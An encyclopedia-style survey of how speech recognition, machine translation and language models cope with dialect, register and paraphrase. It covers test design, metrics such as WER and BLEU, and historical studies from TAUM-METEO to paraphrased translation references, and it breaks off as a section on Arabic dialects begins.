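# Robustness of language and speech systems to dialect, register and paraphrase

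## What the tests change and what they hold constant

Robustness to language variation is how well a language or speech system keeps working when people say the same thing in different ways. A speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, may transcribe a newsreader almost perfectly but garble the words of a shopkeeper from the next town. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a piece of writing, may solve an arithmetic problem in textbook English but fail when the same problem is worded like a text message. Researchers test for these weaknesses by changing the wording or the voice, keeping the meaning the same, and comparing the results.

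Part of the concern is fairness. The filters that developers use to select training text can exclude English dialects other than Standard American and British, as Ziems, Held and colleagues point out in *Multi-VALUE* (2022). People who use those dialects may then get worse service from language systems, or have to change how they talk in order to use them.

### Dialect, register and paraphrase

A dialect is a variety of a language tied to a region or social group, with its own sounds, words and grammar. The standard variety, such as Standard American English or Modern Standard Arabic, is also a dialect, and it dominates schools, publishing and most training data. In *Standard English*, the linguist Trudgill estimates that only 12 to 15 per cent of people in Britain speak the standard variety natively, and argues that grammar sets it apart, not pronunciation. People can speak Standard English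 with a Scottish or New Zealand accent, so a speech recogniser can fail because of a speaker's accent even when every word is standard.

Register is the way language changes with the situation, for example between a legal letter, a text message and casual speech. Trudgill uses "style" for formality and "register" only for subject matter, but the broad sense is enough for testing. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning, within one dialect and register.

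Here is one request in all three kinds of variation. The right answer is always 90 dollars.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original (standard variety, neutral register) | My brother usually works six hours on Fridays, and he earns 15 dollars an hour. How much does he earn on a Friday? |
| Dialect (African American English) | My brother be working six hours on Fridays, and he earn 15 dollars an hour. How much do he earn on a Friday? |
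| Register (text message) | my brother usually does 6 hrs on fridays at 15 bucks an hr, whats he get for a friday |
| Register (formal letter) | I should be grateful if you would calculate my brother's earnings for a Friday, on which day he ordinarily works six hours at an hourly rate of 15 dollars. |
| Paraphrase | On Fridays my brother's shift is normally six hours long, and his pay is 15 dollars an hour. What are his earnings for one Friday? |

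The dialect version uses two features that *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) lists for African American English, which many researchers call African American Vernacular English. One is the present-tense verb without its final -s ("he earn"). The other is habitual "be", which marks something that happens repeatedly. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) glosses "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I am usually in my office by 7:30". The dialect version of the request omits "usually" because "be" already expresses that meaning.

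Dialect and register can vary independently. Trudgill classes "The old man was bloody knackered after his long trip" as Standard English, despite its slang and swearing. His example "Father were very tired after his lengthy journey" is rather formal, but the verb "were" marks it as a northern English dialect. African American English also has a formal register. Language Jones' *What's in a name?* credits Arthur Spears with showing this, against earlier researchers who had treated the whole variety as casual speech, and gives Martin Luther King's speeches as an example.

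Dialect and register often change together. Somebody texting a friend in dialect is also writing informally, with abbreviations and no capitals. If a test compares that message with a textbook sentence, it changes both at once, and either could cause a worse answer. Paraphrasing can also change register. Replacing "bought" with "acquired" is a standard example of rewording by synonym, but it arguably makes the sentence more formal too.

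### Holding the meaning still

A perturbation is any deliberate change to an input that should leave the right answer unchanged. Changes in dialect, register and phrasing all qualify, and so do typing errors and stray spaces. Researchers usually study perturbations with a parallel test set, which holds each item (one question or sentence) in two or more versions with the same meaning. This keeps the difficulty of the underlying task constant, so a difference in score between versions should come from the wording.

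These tests work only if the meaning stays fixed. If the rewording changes the right answer, the test will wrongly count a model's changed answer as an error.

Whether two sentences mean the same thing depends on how strict the standard is. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, note that logic demands strict equivalence, whereas linguists accept approximate equivalence. They sort approximate paraphrases into 25 classes, one of which covers rough numerical equivalents, such as saying that Disneyland is "32 miles from here" or "around 30 minutes from here". Two annotators accepted 95 per cent of the sentence pairs in that class. Such a substitution is fine in everyday paraphrase but would ruin a test question that asks for the distance.

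Test builders therefore need a stricter rule. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers checked the sentence pairs and were told to reject any pair with a flipped negation, a changed number or name, a reversed comparison, a swapped subject and object, or a meaningful change of tense or modality (such as "must" for "might"). They were not to reject a pair for differences in style alone.

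In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) instead treat a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. Of the cases judged, 99.8 per cent kept all the crucial information. A language model did most of the judging, and three expert annotators also labelled samples of the riskiest changes, such as typing errors and merged words. This criterion suits sums and multiple-choice questions, but is less useful for requests for advice, which have no answer key and where a change of tone might reasonably change the reply.

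Other checks have had worse results. For *Adaptive Distraction* (2025), five students compared 800 original questions with versions that a language model had altered. Depending on the source of the questions, they judged that 87 to 94 per cent of the pairs were equivalent in meaning and that 91 to 99 per cent had the same answer. If the answer key is wrong for 9 in 100 altered questions, as the lowest figure implies, a perfect model would score 91 per cent and appear to have lost 9 points. The altered questions therefore need checking before a drop of 9 points or less is attributed to the model.

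### Where the versions come from

The simplest method is to collect natural speech or text from different groups of people and score the system on each group. Nobody has to imitate a dialect, but the content is not held constant. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) audited five commercial recognisers on interview clips matched by the speaker's age and gender and by clip length. The speakers were saying different things, except in a subset of identical short phrases.

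Human rewriting changes a problem's dialect while holding its content constant. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lin, Mao and colleagues built a parallel set of 1,216 reasoning problems from seven existing tests. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite the problems so that they sounded natural and kept every number and condition. Other speakers of the dialect checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that they kept the essential information. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, flagged possible errors for people to check. Rewrites that failed went back to the writers.

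Each item still reflects one person's phrasing, which is a weakness. Lin and colleagues could afford only one writer and one naturalness checker per problem, and they acknowledge that this introduces subjectivity.

Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, used a corpus in which speakers of 20 Japanese dialects had each turned a set of standard sentences into their own dialect aloud. The corpus had no recordings of the standard sentences, so the researchers made them with a speech synthesiser. The dialect and standard recordings match in content, but the comparison is complicated by the use of human voices for the dialects and a synthetic voice for the standard sentences.

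Automatic rewriting, by rules or by a language model, is much cheaper, but the output may not be what people actually say. Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 189 grammatical features across 50 English dialects. A program parses a standard sentence, finds the places where a feature could occur, and inserts it with a probability that depends on how common the feature is in the dialect, from 30 per cent for rare features to 100 per cent for obligatory ones. The rules are meant to change grammar but not meaning, so the original answer key still applies. Native speakers accepted 82.7 per cent of the transformed questions in Chicano English but only 66.1 per cent in Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the greater density of features in Indian English, which creates more chances for error in each sentence.

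Lin and colleagues tried rules of this kind on their own problems and found that models lost less performance on the rule-made versions than on the human ones. They attribute the difference to rules missing the phrasing of real speakers. For example, a human writer used "wrap it up" where a standard instruction had told the model to encode the answer. This explanation is plausible, but "wrap it up" may also simply be vaguer than "encode". In that case, part of the larger loss comes from a change in meaning, which the checks for essential information would have had to catch.

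A language model can do the rewriting without any rules. For the dialect test *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o was given three example sentences per dialect and converted whole test questions. For paraphrases, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes prompting a model for five rewordings of each question, with the answer choices kept in the same order. According to earlier work summarised in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models' attempts at African American English are often ungrammatical and rely on stereotypes. Romanou and colleagues suspect that models tend to standardise questions when paraphrasing them, which would bias the test in the opposite direction by making the new versions easier than the originals.

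### Scoring speech and translation

For speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct human transcript in whichever way needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words the person spoke. Suppose a speaker says "he be working on Fridays" and the system writes "he working on Friday". The system has deleted "be" and substituted "Friday" for "Fridays", which is two errors in five words, so WER is 0.4. A lower WER is better, and insertions can push it above 1.

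In this example, the two errors also make a weekly habit read like a single occasion. WER does not reflect this change in meaning because it counts every word the same. A transcript that lost two harmless filler words out of five would also score 0.4. Martin and Tang make this criticism based on their own results with habitual "be".

A sentence can be translated correctly in many ways, so comparing a machine translation word by word with a single reference would be unfair. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced a score based on the proportions of single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences in a machine translation that also occur in at least one human reference translation. A repeated word gets credit only as many times as it appears in any one reference, so a translation consisting of "the" seven times gets credit for two of them if no reference contains more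 than two. The score is the geometric mean of the four proportions, lowered if the translation is shorter than the references. It ranges from 0 to 1, but even a human translator scored only 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two on the same sentences. BLEU scores from tests with different numbers of references are therefore not comparable. BLEU is also sensitive to paraphrase. If every reference has "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points for a correct phrase. Papineni and colleagues expected such losses to cancel out over a large test set. They may cancel out less well when the source is informal, since a system that correctly translates slang into slang can lose points against a neutral reference.

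### Drop, ratio and consistency

For questions with a right answer, accuracy is the share that the system answers correctly. The drop is the score on the original version minus the score on the changed version. It is easy to interpret but depends on the original score, so a system that starts at 20 per cent cannot lose 30 points.

Mizumoto and colleagues therefore divide the score on the changed input by the score on the original, so that 1 means no loss. Using this ratio instead of the difference can reverse a ranking. On one of their sentence sets, the text model Sarashina fell from a BLEU score of 0.319 on standard Japanese to 0.268 on dialect. A speech language model (one that takes audio directly, with no separate transcription step) built on a different text model fell from 0.206 to 0.160. Sarashina lost more points, 0.051 against 0.046, but was more robust by the ratio, at 0.84 against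 0.78.

The ratio can also understate losses on multiple-choice tests because it includes marks earned by guessing. With four options, guessing earns 25 per cent on average, so a model that falls from 30 to 25 per cent has lost its entire advantage over guessing but still has a ratio of 0.83.

Both measures compare totals, so they can miss changes on individual items. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right in the original wording, then after rewording gets 9 of those wrong and 7 others right, its total falls by only 2 even though 16 results changed.

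| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 71 | 9 | 80 |
| Wrong originally | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by 2 points, from 80 to 78 per cent, a ratio of 0.975. Although 16 items have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, these figures make the model look robust.

Consistency measures how often a system gives the same answer to all versions of an item, whether or not the answer is right. Here it is between 71 and 84 per cent, depending on how many of the 13 items that were wrong both times got the same wrong answer twice. High consistency does not by itself make a system good, since a model that answers "C" to everything is perfectly consistent.

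Actual results resemble the invented ones. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) presents a scoring method for multiple-choice tests that aims to remove the advantage an answer gets from familiar phrasing. In English, switching to this method turned 102 answers from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by only 1.9 points even though 251 answers changed.

Whether a small drop is statistically significant depends on the balance between losses and gains. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues apply to their paired problems, excludes every item that stayed right or stayed wrong. In its simplest form, it squares the difference between losses and gains and divides by their sum. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For 9 losses and 7 gains, the result is 0.25, which is no evidence of a drop. For 149 losses and 102 gains, it is 8.8,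 which is significant even though the percentage drop is almost the same.

A stricter score counts an item only if the model gets every version right. In the example, that score would be 71 per cent. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports this score for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answered 76.3 per cent of the questions correctly in their original wording and 58.5 per cent correctly in every wording. The score can fall as a test adds rewordings, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were.

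Each of these measures describes one model under one kind of change, so none shows whether a model that handles one change well also handles the others. A single trait may largely determine how well a model handles dialect, text-message spelling and rewording, in which case one good test could replace the rest. Or these may be separate sensitivities, and a model that handles paraphrase well could still fail speakers of African American English. To find out, researchers have to give the same models several tests that each give similar results when repeated (reliability), and check whether tests meant to measure the same property agree (convergent validity).

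## Restricted text and read speech, 1970s to 1990s

The first useful language systems avoided most of this variation. Their developers built each system around one narrow kind of text or around prepared sentences that people read aloud. When the developers tried to relax these restrictions, they saw how much they had helped.

### Sublanguages and the weather

TAUM, a machine translation group at the Université de Montréal, spent the early 1970s on a general program for translating English into French. By 1973 the program could handle most of the complexities of English sentences, according to Kittredge in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada*. But no computer could load all its rules into working memory, and the grammar was still incomplete. The group decided to start with a kind of text that needed fewer rules.

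Such texts use a sublanguage, a narrow register in which specialists write about one subject, with its own limits on vocabulary, meaning and grammar. Lehrberger (1982), in *Automatic Translation and the Concept of Sublanguage*, describes one based on 70,000 words of aircraft maintenance instructions. Manuals of this kind use perhaps 40,000 different words, compared with about 450,000 entries in a large English dictionary. The instructions contained no exclamations, direct questions or verbs in the simple past tense.

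Lehrberger thought the small number of meanings per word mattered more than the small vocabulary. To find the structure of a sentence, a program has to consider every part of speech each word could be. In "Check pump case drain fitting", all five words can be nouns or verbs in general English, which gives 32 combinations. In the manuals "case" is never a verb, so 16 remain. Restrictions on meaning also help. A program could misread "uses engine fuel for cooling purposes" as saying that the purposes are cooled. In an aircraft manual only physical objects are cooled, so adding that restriction to the dictionary entry for "cool" prevents the mistake. The same restriction would cause errors in general English, where tempers can also cool.

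All this depends on writers keeping to the norms of the field. The people who wrote the manuals had a booklet on format and style to follow, so their discipline was part of what made the text translatable.

TAUM delivered its first practical system, TAUM-METEO, to the Canadian government in 1976 to translate weather bulletins. Bulletins typically contain sentences such as "Rain occasionally mixed with sleet today", with no articles and no tensed verb. METEO's grammar recognised only five types of sentence: place names, weather conditions, highs and lows, the outlook for the next day, and the bulletin's heading. For a sentence about conditions, the program looked up each word, searched for a condition such as "rain" or "cloudy", and attached any phrases that qualified it or gave a place or time. It then put the French words in order and added their endings.

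METEO sent an English sentence untranslated to a human translator if it contained a word missing from the dictionary or an unfamiliar construction. About 20 per cent of the input went to translators this way, and the rest needed no human revision. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*, put METEO's workload at 8.5 million words a year and knew of no other system that produced high-quality translations without revision.

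Most of the rejected sentences had faulty punctuation, spacing or formatting, and many others contained an unknown word. Unusual grammar was the rarest cause. It sometimes appeared when forecasters dropped the telegraphic style to give an urgent warning about dangerous weather. Kittredge cites a report from Winnipeg warning that "persons in or near this area should be on the lookout", which METEO's grammar did not cover because it has a tensed verb. Sentences outside the usual style made up less than 1 per cent of a typical text, and TAUM judged it more efficient to leave them to a person than to enlarge the program greatly for uncertain results.

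METEO was therefore fragile, but its failures gave translators more work rather than putting incorrect French into storm warnings. A system that always returned a translation would have had to guess at the sentences METEO could not translate.

### Aircraft manuals

TAUM began work on aircraft maintenance manuals in 1976. Kittredge mentions one aircraft with 90 million words of documentation, which the four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate into French. The manuals were still written in a sublanguage, but a much less restricted one than that of weather bulletins.

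Long strings of nouns were particularly hard to translate. The program had to parse "wing fold logic tree diagram" as a diagram of a logic tree for the folding of a wing. Lehrberger counted about 4,400 different strings of nouns and adjectives in the 70,000 words. Instructions joined by "and" could also be ambiguous. "Remove dust cap and drain plug" could mean to remove two parts, or to remove the cap and then drain the plug. TAUM-AVIATION rejected the second reading because its dictionary did not allow plugs to be drained.

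Some words also needed different translations in different parts of the manual. A "valve" is usually a *clapet* in the section on hydraulics and a *soupape* or *valve* in the section on motors. The text might refer only to "this valve", with the type identified in the previous sentence, but the program translated one sentence at a time.

The designers again preferred no output to bad output. They avoided methods that would salvage a partial analysis, because the results were too unpredictable. As of 1981, the system gave no translation for between 20 and 40 per cent of sentences. The translations it did produce normally needed revision, unlike METEO's.

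In 1980 an independent consultant tested the system on new hydraulics manuals. It translated somewhat more than half of the text units, and the consultant rated the quality of its output at 80 per cent of that of unrevised human translation. Revisers needed at least twice as long to correct this output as to correct a human first draft. Machine translation with revision cost just over 18 Canadian cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation with revision.

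To pay for itself, the system would have had to translate at least 6 million words a year, which would have meant covering more subjects than hydraulics. Each new subject required more dictionary entries, and a thousand entries could take a specialist several months. The government's Translation Bureau stopped the funding, and the TAUM group broke up.

In the project's final year, the group took a system developed on hydraulics manuals and tried it on electronics manuals, which would now count as a robustness test. After a few corrections, the program analysed sentence structure better in electronics than it had in hydraulics. This comparison is a little unfair to the original grammar, since the group had spent a few person-months improving the system between the two tests. Isabelle and Bourbeau report that the restrictions on meaning written for hydraulics, which had made translation possible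 within that subject, worked so poorly in electronics that they did more harm than good. Translation systems later had a comparable problem with Arabic dialects, whose words and grammar differ from those of Modern Standard Arabic.

### Reading a question and asking one

Speech researchers restricted their material by having people read aloud. Read speech was much cheaper to collect than spontaneous speech and let researchers control the words. Resource Management, a standard dataset of the late 1980s, consisted of queries to a naval database, read aloud. The queries used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the compilers removed recordings with hesitations or self-corrections. Recognisers typically had a word error rate (WER) of around 5 per cent on this dataset.

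In the next shared task, the Airline Travel Information System (ATIS), people asked a computer about flights in their own words, and WER rose above 10 per cent. The rise is weak evidence about the effect of speaking style, because the new recordings also had longer sentences, unfamiliar words and background noise from ordinary offices.

In a 1992 experiment at SRI International, a research institute in California, Butzberger, Murveit and colleagues took 241 spontaneous travel queries and had the speakers read them aloud later (*Spontaneous Speech Effects In Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Applications*). They turned off the recogniser's grammar, which favours likely sequences of words, so that only the sound of the speech would matter. The word error rate was 33 per cent on the read versions and 43 per cent on the spontaneous ones.

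Butzberger and colleagues then split the spontaneous queries by whether they contained a disfluency. The 97 that did had a WER of 56 per cent, and the 144 that did not had a WER of 32 per cent, about the same as read speech. They concluded that disfluencies accounted for the gap between spontaneous and read speech. Part of the problem was simple to fix, since this recogniser had no entries for "uh", "um" or a breath. As a result, 92 per cent of filled pauses caused an error.

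One reason to be careful with this result is that the 33 per cent comes from all 241 read queries, with no separate figure for the 144 that had been fluent when spoken spontaneously. Those 144 may have been easier to recognise to begin with. The published rates imply that the disfluent queries, 40 per cent of the set, contained about 46 per cent of the words, so they were longer on average, though the hesitations may account for some of that. If the fluent queries had a WER of, say, 28 per cent when read, speaking them spontaneously still raised it by 4 points.

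The other is that "disfluent" covered not only stumbles but also mispronounced words and words the speaker had lengthened or stressed too much. Lengthening was the most common type, occurring in 36 queries, while filled pauses occurred in 24. Once the researchers had set all these aside, the remaining speech was bound to sound more like reading.

### The same words three ways

In 1995 Mitch Weintraub and colleagues at SRI ran an experiment in which speakers held a spontaneous telephone conversation, then read a transcript of it aloud and acted it out as if it were spontaneous. *Modeling Systematic Variations in Pronunciation via a Language-Dependent Hidden Speaking Mode*, by Ostendorf, Byrne and colleagues, reports the results.

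| WER (per cent) | Read | Acted | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, travel queries | 33 | not tested | 43 (fluent 32, disfluent 56) |
| 1995, telephone conversations | 28.8 | 37.4 | 52.6 |

For each possible transcript, a recogniser combines a score for how well the words fit the sound with a score for how likely the words are to occur together. Conversation can lower both scores, since people mumble and use slang and broken grammar. Researchers who compare conversations with newsreading cannot tell which problem caused the errors. The 1995 design kept the wording and each speaker's accent and vocabulary the same in all three versions, so only the delivery changed. In conversation, "because" can lose its first syllable, and a short grammatical word can shrink to a few milliseconds of sound.

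The readings came after the conversations, so practice may have made them a little clearer, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the 23.8-point gap. A later analysis also points to pronunciation. For *Transforming Spontaneous to Read Speech* (2005), Ellis aligned matched read and spontaneous recordings from an SRI collection and found that the resonances of the voice moved over a narrower range in the spontaneous versions, a sign of less distinct articulation.

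Acting raised WER by 8.6 points over reading, just over a third of the full increase, so a test that relied on actors would have detected the problem but badly underestimated it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

In the 1992 study, the gap between spontaneous and read speech disappeared when fluent speech was carefully selected. The 1995 study does not report fluent speech separately, so the two studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. But even before any selection, the gap was larger in 1995. The word error rate on spontaneous speech was 1.8 times the rate on read speech, compared with 1.3 times in 1992.

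The task is a likely reason. A traveller asking a computer for flights has one short question, and Butzberger and colleagues found that people often over-pronounced words after the system had misunderstood them. Speakers can be less careful when talking to another person, and Ostendorf and colleagues note that people tend to slur information the listener already knows.

The telephone may also have contributed to the 1995 gap. ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University, lists limited bandwidth and line noise among the reasons telephone conversations are hard to recognise. Neither can explain the gap alone, since all three versions went over a telephone channel, but they could have widened it if a poor line damages mumbled words more than clear ones.

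How well the speakers know each other could also affect recognition accuracy. In an American evaluation in autumn 1997, six research groups ran their recognisers on telephone conversations between strangers (Switchboard-II) and mostly between relatives and close friends (CallHome). ISIP published WERs of 35 to 43 per cent on Switchboard-II and 54 to 58 per cent on CallHome, and every system did at least 15 points worse on CallHome. This fits the idea that people speak less clearly to those they know well, but the words also differed between the two sets, and many CallHome calls were international, so the lines may have been worse.

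The most plausible explanation is that people slur their speech more when talking to a person than when querying a machine, and that the telephone made the speech harder to recognise. No experiment here varied the listener and the channel separately, so the size of each effect is unknown. Telephone conversations remained harder to recognise than read speech. *ASR Benchmarking* (2024) reports that the recogniser Canary had a WER of 19 per cent on read audiobooks and 54 per cent on telephone conversations.

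### Machines and human listeners

A high error rate on conversation might mean that the recordings were unintelligible. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) checked this by collecting the lowest published error rates for machines and people on six sets of recordings. The table shows some of these rates.

| Speech | Machine error (per cent) | Human error (per cent) | Machine ÷ human |
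|---|---|---|---|
| Read strings of digits (whole strings wrong) | 0.72 | 0.009 | 80 |
| Spoken letters of the alphabet | 5 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Read naval queries | 3.6 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Read business news, close microphone | 6.6 | 0.4 | 17 |
| Read business news, cheap microphone | 24 | 0.8 | 30 |
| Telephone conversations | 43 | 4 | 11 |

People could understand the conversations, so the sound contained enough information to recognize the words. Lippmann concluded that the human advantage generally grows with more difficult material, such as spontaneous speech. The gap does grow in percentage points, from less than 1 for digits to 39 for conversation, but as a ratio the advantage is much smaller for conversation than for digits. People also find conversation harder, and machines were already far behind them on the easiest material.

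The two rows for business news are better evidence about robustness because they compare the same type of speech on different microphones. The cheap microphone roughly doubled the human error rate but multiplied the recogniser's by 3.6, even though the recogniser had methods for adapting to different microphones.

Lippmann also shows how much recognisers relied on predictable wording. Without a grammar, the best error rate on the naval queries rose from 3.6 to 17 per cent. In a comparable test, people heard nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive", where context gives little help, and got only 2 per cent of the words wrong. The grammar was making up for the recognisers' poor recognition of sounds, which it does less well when speakers phrase things unexpectedly.

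The comparison has weaknesses that partly offset each other. It favours machines by using a separate recogniser tuned to each set. It also favours people in some studies, which let them listen repeatedly, corrected their spelling or took a majority vote among three listeners. The human figure for naval queries comes from a single listener. For the letters, people had the harder task because they heard continuous spelling, while the machine received one letter at a time. None of this could plausibly explain a difference between 4 and 43 per cent.

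### Training on more than one style

If recognisers failed on conversation because they had been trained on read speech, training them on spontaneous speech should help. Butzberger and colleagues tested this on 447 spontaneous travel queries. A recogniser trained on 7,932 read travel sentences had a word error rate (WER) of 15.2 per cent, while one trained on 6,745 spontaneous sentences had a WER of 10.2 per cent. Adding read sentences from other collections to the first recogniser's training data, for a total of about 16,000, only reduced its WER to 14.6 per cent.

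The match in speaking style is a better explanation for why the spontaneous recordings helped than their coverage of the sound combinations in the test. To compare coverage, the researchers measured how detailed the recogniser's sound models were for the test speech, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were about equal, at 6.14 after training on all the read speech and 6.03 after training on the spontaneous speech.

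Training a recogniser on the style of speech used in the test helps little if users change their style. People naturally slow down when a recogniser keeps making mistakes, sometimes leaving a gap after each word. Although isolated words are in principle easier to recognise, recognisers trained only on continuous speech typically made many more errors when people slowed down in this way.

Alleva, Huang and colleagues (1998), in *Can continuous speech recognizers handle isolated speech?*, trained a recogniser on several speaking styles to deal with this. On a test set containing both isolated and continuous speech, its WER was 7.0 per cent, more than a third lower than the 10.9 per cent for the same system trained only on continuous speech. The figure pools the two styles, so it does not show how much of the gain came from each. It also does not show whether the training would help with a style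 absent from it, such as the slurred speech of a conversation between friends.

### Adapting to an accent

Accents are more consistent than casual speech, which makes them easier for engineers to handle. A recogniser contains a pronunciation dictionary, which lists the sounds in each word, so one approach was to add the pronunciations of the new accent. Humphries, Woodland and Pearce (1996), in *Using accent-specific pronunciation modelling for robust speech recognition*, did this for a recogniser trained on speakers from London and South East England. They transcribed the sounds of speakers from Lancashire and Yorkshire, worked out which sounds changed and in what contexts, and used these patterns to generate a new dictionary. Errors on the northern speakers fell by almost 20 per cent.

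Extra pronunciations can also cause confusion, because they make more words sound alike. Ostendorf and colleagues tried them on American telephone conversations. In one recogniser, WER fell from 39.0 to 37.6 per cent once the dictionary also recorded how likely each pronunciation was. In another, where the researchers added pronunciations for only the 100 most frequent words, WER rose from 47.0 to 47.1 per cent.

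The alternative was to adjust the recogniser's model of the sounds themselves. Researchers had developed such methods to tune a recogniser to one person's voice, and in 1997 Diakoloukas, Digalakis and colleagues applied them to a regional accent in *Development of Dialect-Specific Speech Recognizers Using Adaptation Methods*. They trained their recogniser on about 21,000 sentences read by people from Stockholm. Its WER was 8.9 per cent on Stockholm speakers but 25.08 per cent on speakers from Scania, in the far south of Sweden, who turn long vowels into diphthongs and pronounce "r" at the back of the mouth. The speakers read prepared sentences, so the test covered accent but not dialect words or grammar.

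The recogniser represented each speech sound by a set of bell curves over acoustic measurements. Adaptation moved the centre *m* of each curve to a new position:

$$m' = Am + b$$

The matrix *A* and vector *b* are estimated from recordings of the new accent. Many curves share the same *A* and *b*, so a few sentences are enough to move them all, including curves for sounds those sentences barely contain. A second step then adjusted individual curves wherever there was enough Scanian speech to justify it.

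Adapting the recogniser with 198 Scanian sentences reduced WER from 25.08 to 9.37 per cent, and using 3,814 sentences reduced it to 6.40 per cent. The latter is lower than the Stockholm figure, but the speakers were different, so it does not mean that the recogniser had become better at Scanian than at Stockholm speech. Adaptation clearly outperformed training a new recogniser from scratch when fewer than 1,000 Scanian sentences were available. It worked about as well with recordings from 6 speakers as from 31, since the original training had already covered much of the variation between individual voices. Diakoloukas and colleagues do not report whether the adapted recogniser still worked for Stockholm speakers.

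All eight test speakers benefited, which supports the idea that the accent differed consistently from Stockholm speech. They did not benefit equally. After adaptation on 198 sentences, one speaker had a WER of 5.26 per cent and another 13.93 per cent. Eight people are too few to show whether such differences are related to age, gender or social group. Later audits examined that question with many more speakers.

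## Translation of paraphrases, dialect and informal text since 2002

TAUM's translation systems rejected sentences that their rules did not cover. Later systems learned from large collections of translated text and returned a translation for almost anything, so their failures were harder to spot. Developers came to rely on automatic scores, especially BLEU. But a low BLEU score can result from either a bad translation or a good one whose wording differs from the reference.

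### Rewording the reference

BLEU can give a correct translation a low score because it paraphrases the reference. BLEU's inventors expected this unfairness to cancel out over a large test set, but that happens only if every system loses about the same number of points. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, found that some kinds of system lose more than others.

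Human translators tend to keep the word order and structure of the source sentence, which gives translations a recognisable style called translationese. A system that translates phrase by phrase will therefore match a human reference translation in more places than an equally accurate system that restructures the sentence, as a native writer might.

Freitag and colleagues hired linguists to reword the German reference translations of 1,997 sentences of English news. In a trial the linguists changed too little to affect the scores much, so the researchers told them to paraphrase as much as possible. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the original German reference kept the English order. A linguist's version means roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin".

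With the new references, the BLEU scores of the best systems fell from about 44 to about 14 on a scale of 0 to 100, but BLEU's ranking of the systems agreed better with human ratings. For 22 systems from the 2019 competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, Kendall's tau between the BLEU and human rankings rose from 0.72 to 0.79. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, BLEU agreed with the human ranking on about 86 per cent of pairs with the old references and 90 per cent with the new ones. For systems from the 2018 competition, tau rose more, from 0.75 to 0.91.

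The choice of reference mattered more for three systems that differed in how natural their German sounded. The first was trained only on translated text. The second added a step that rewrote the output to sound more natural. For the third, developers used back-translation, machine-translating ordinary German text into English and adding the results to the training data.

| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU, original references | BLEU, reworded references |
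|---|---|---|---|
| Translated text only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting step | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original references, BLEU ranked the worst system first. With the reworded references, it ranked the systems correctly, though with gaps of only 0.2 points. The researchers chose these systems because earlier work had shown that BLEU ranked them incorrectly, so its errors will be less severe in most comparisons.

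The matching phrases help to explain the difference. The most frequent four-part match between the output of the competition's winning system and the original references was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. The top matches with the reworded references were phrases with more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Using several references at once, which seems an easier way for BLEU to allow for different wordings, did not help much here. Tau was 0.75 with two ordinary references and stayed there after the researchers added reworded versions of both. The scores hardly changed because the ordinary references already contained most of the phrases that the reworded ones could match.

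In a follow-up, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) asked whether developers would build a better system if they used reworded references from the start. They built two systems following the design of a winning 2019 system, choosing which steps to include by BLEU on ordinary references for the first and by BLEU on reworded ones for the second. Combining the predictions of four models raised BLEU by 2.1 points on the ordinary references used for tuning but lowered it slightly on the reworded ones, so only the first system included this step. The researchers suspect that combining models favours common, average wording.

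The system tuned on reworded references scored 39.8 BLEU on ordinary references, compared with 45.0 for the other system. Yet professional linguists rated its quality higher on average, at 4.72 against 4.27 on a scale from 0 to 6. They also found its output more fluent in 63.8 per cent of comparisons and the other system's more fluent in 27.2 per cent.

Both studies cover English-to-German news translation, so the size of the effect may differ for other languages or kinds of text. But a gap of 5 BLEU points is as large as many that researchers report for dialect and informal text.

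### A little dialect data against a lot of standard data

Arabic speakers mostly write news and official documents in Modern Standard Arabic and talk in regional dialects, some of which are too different for their speakers to understand each other. As social media spread, people began to write in dialect too, but translation systems had almost no translated dialect text to learn from.

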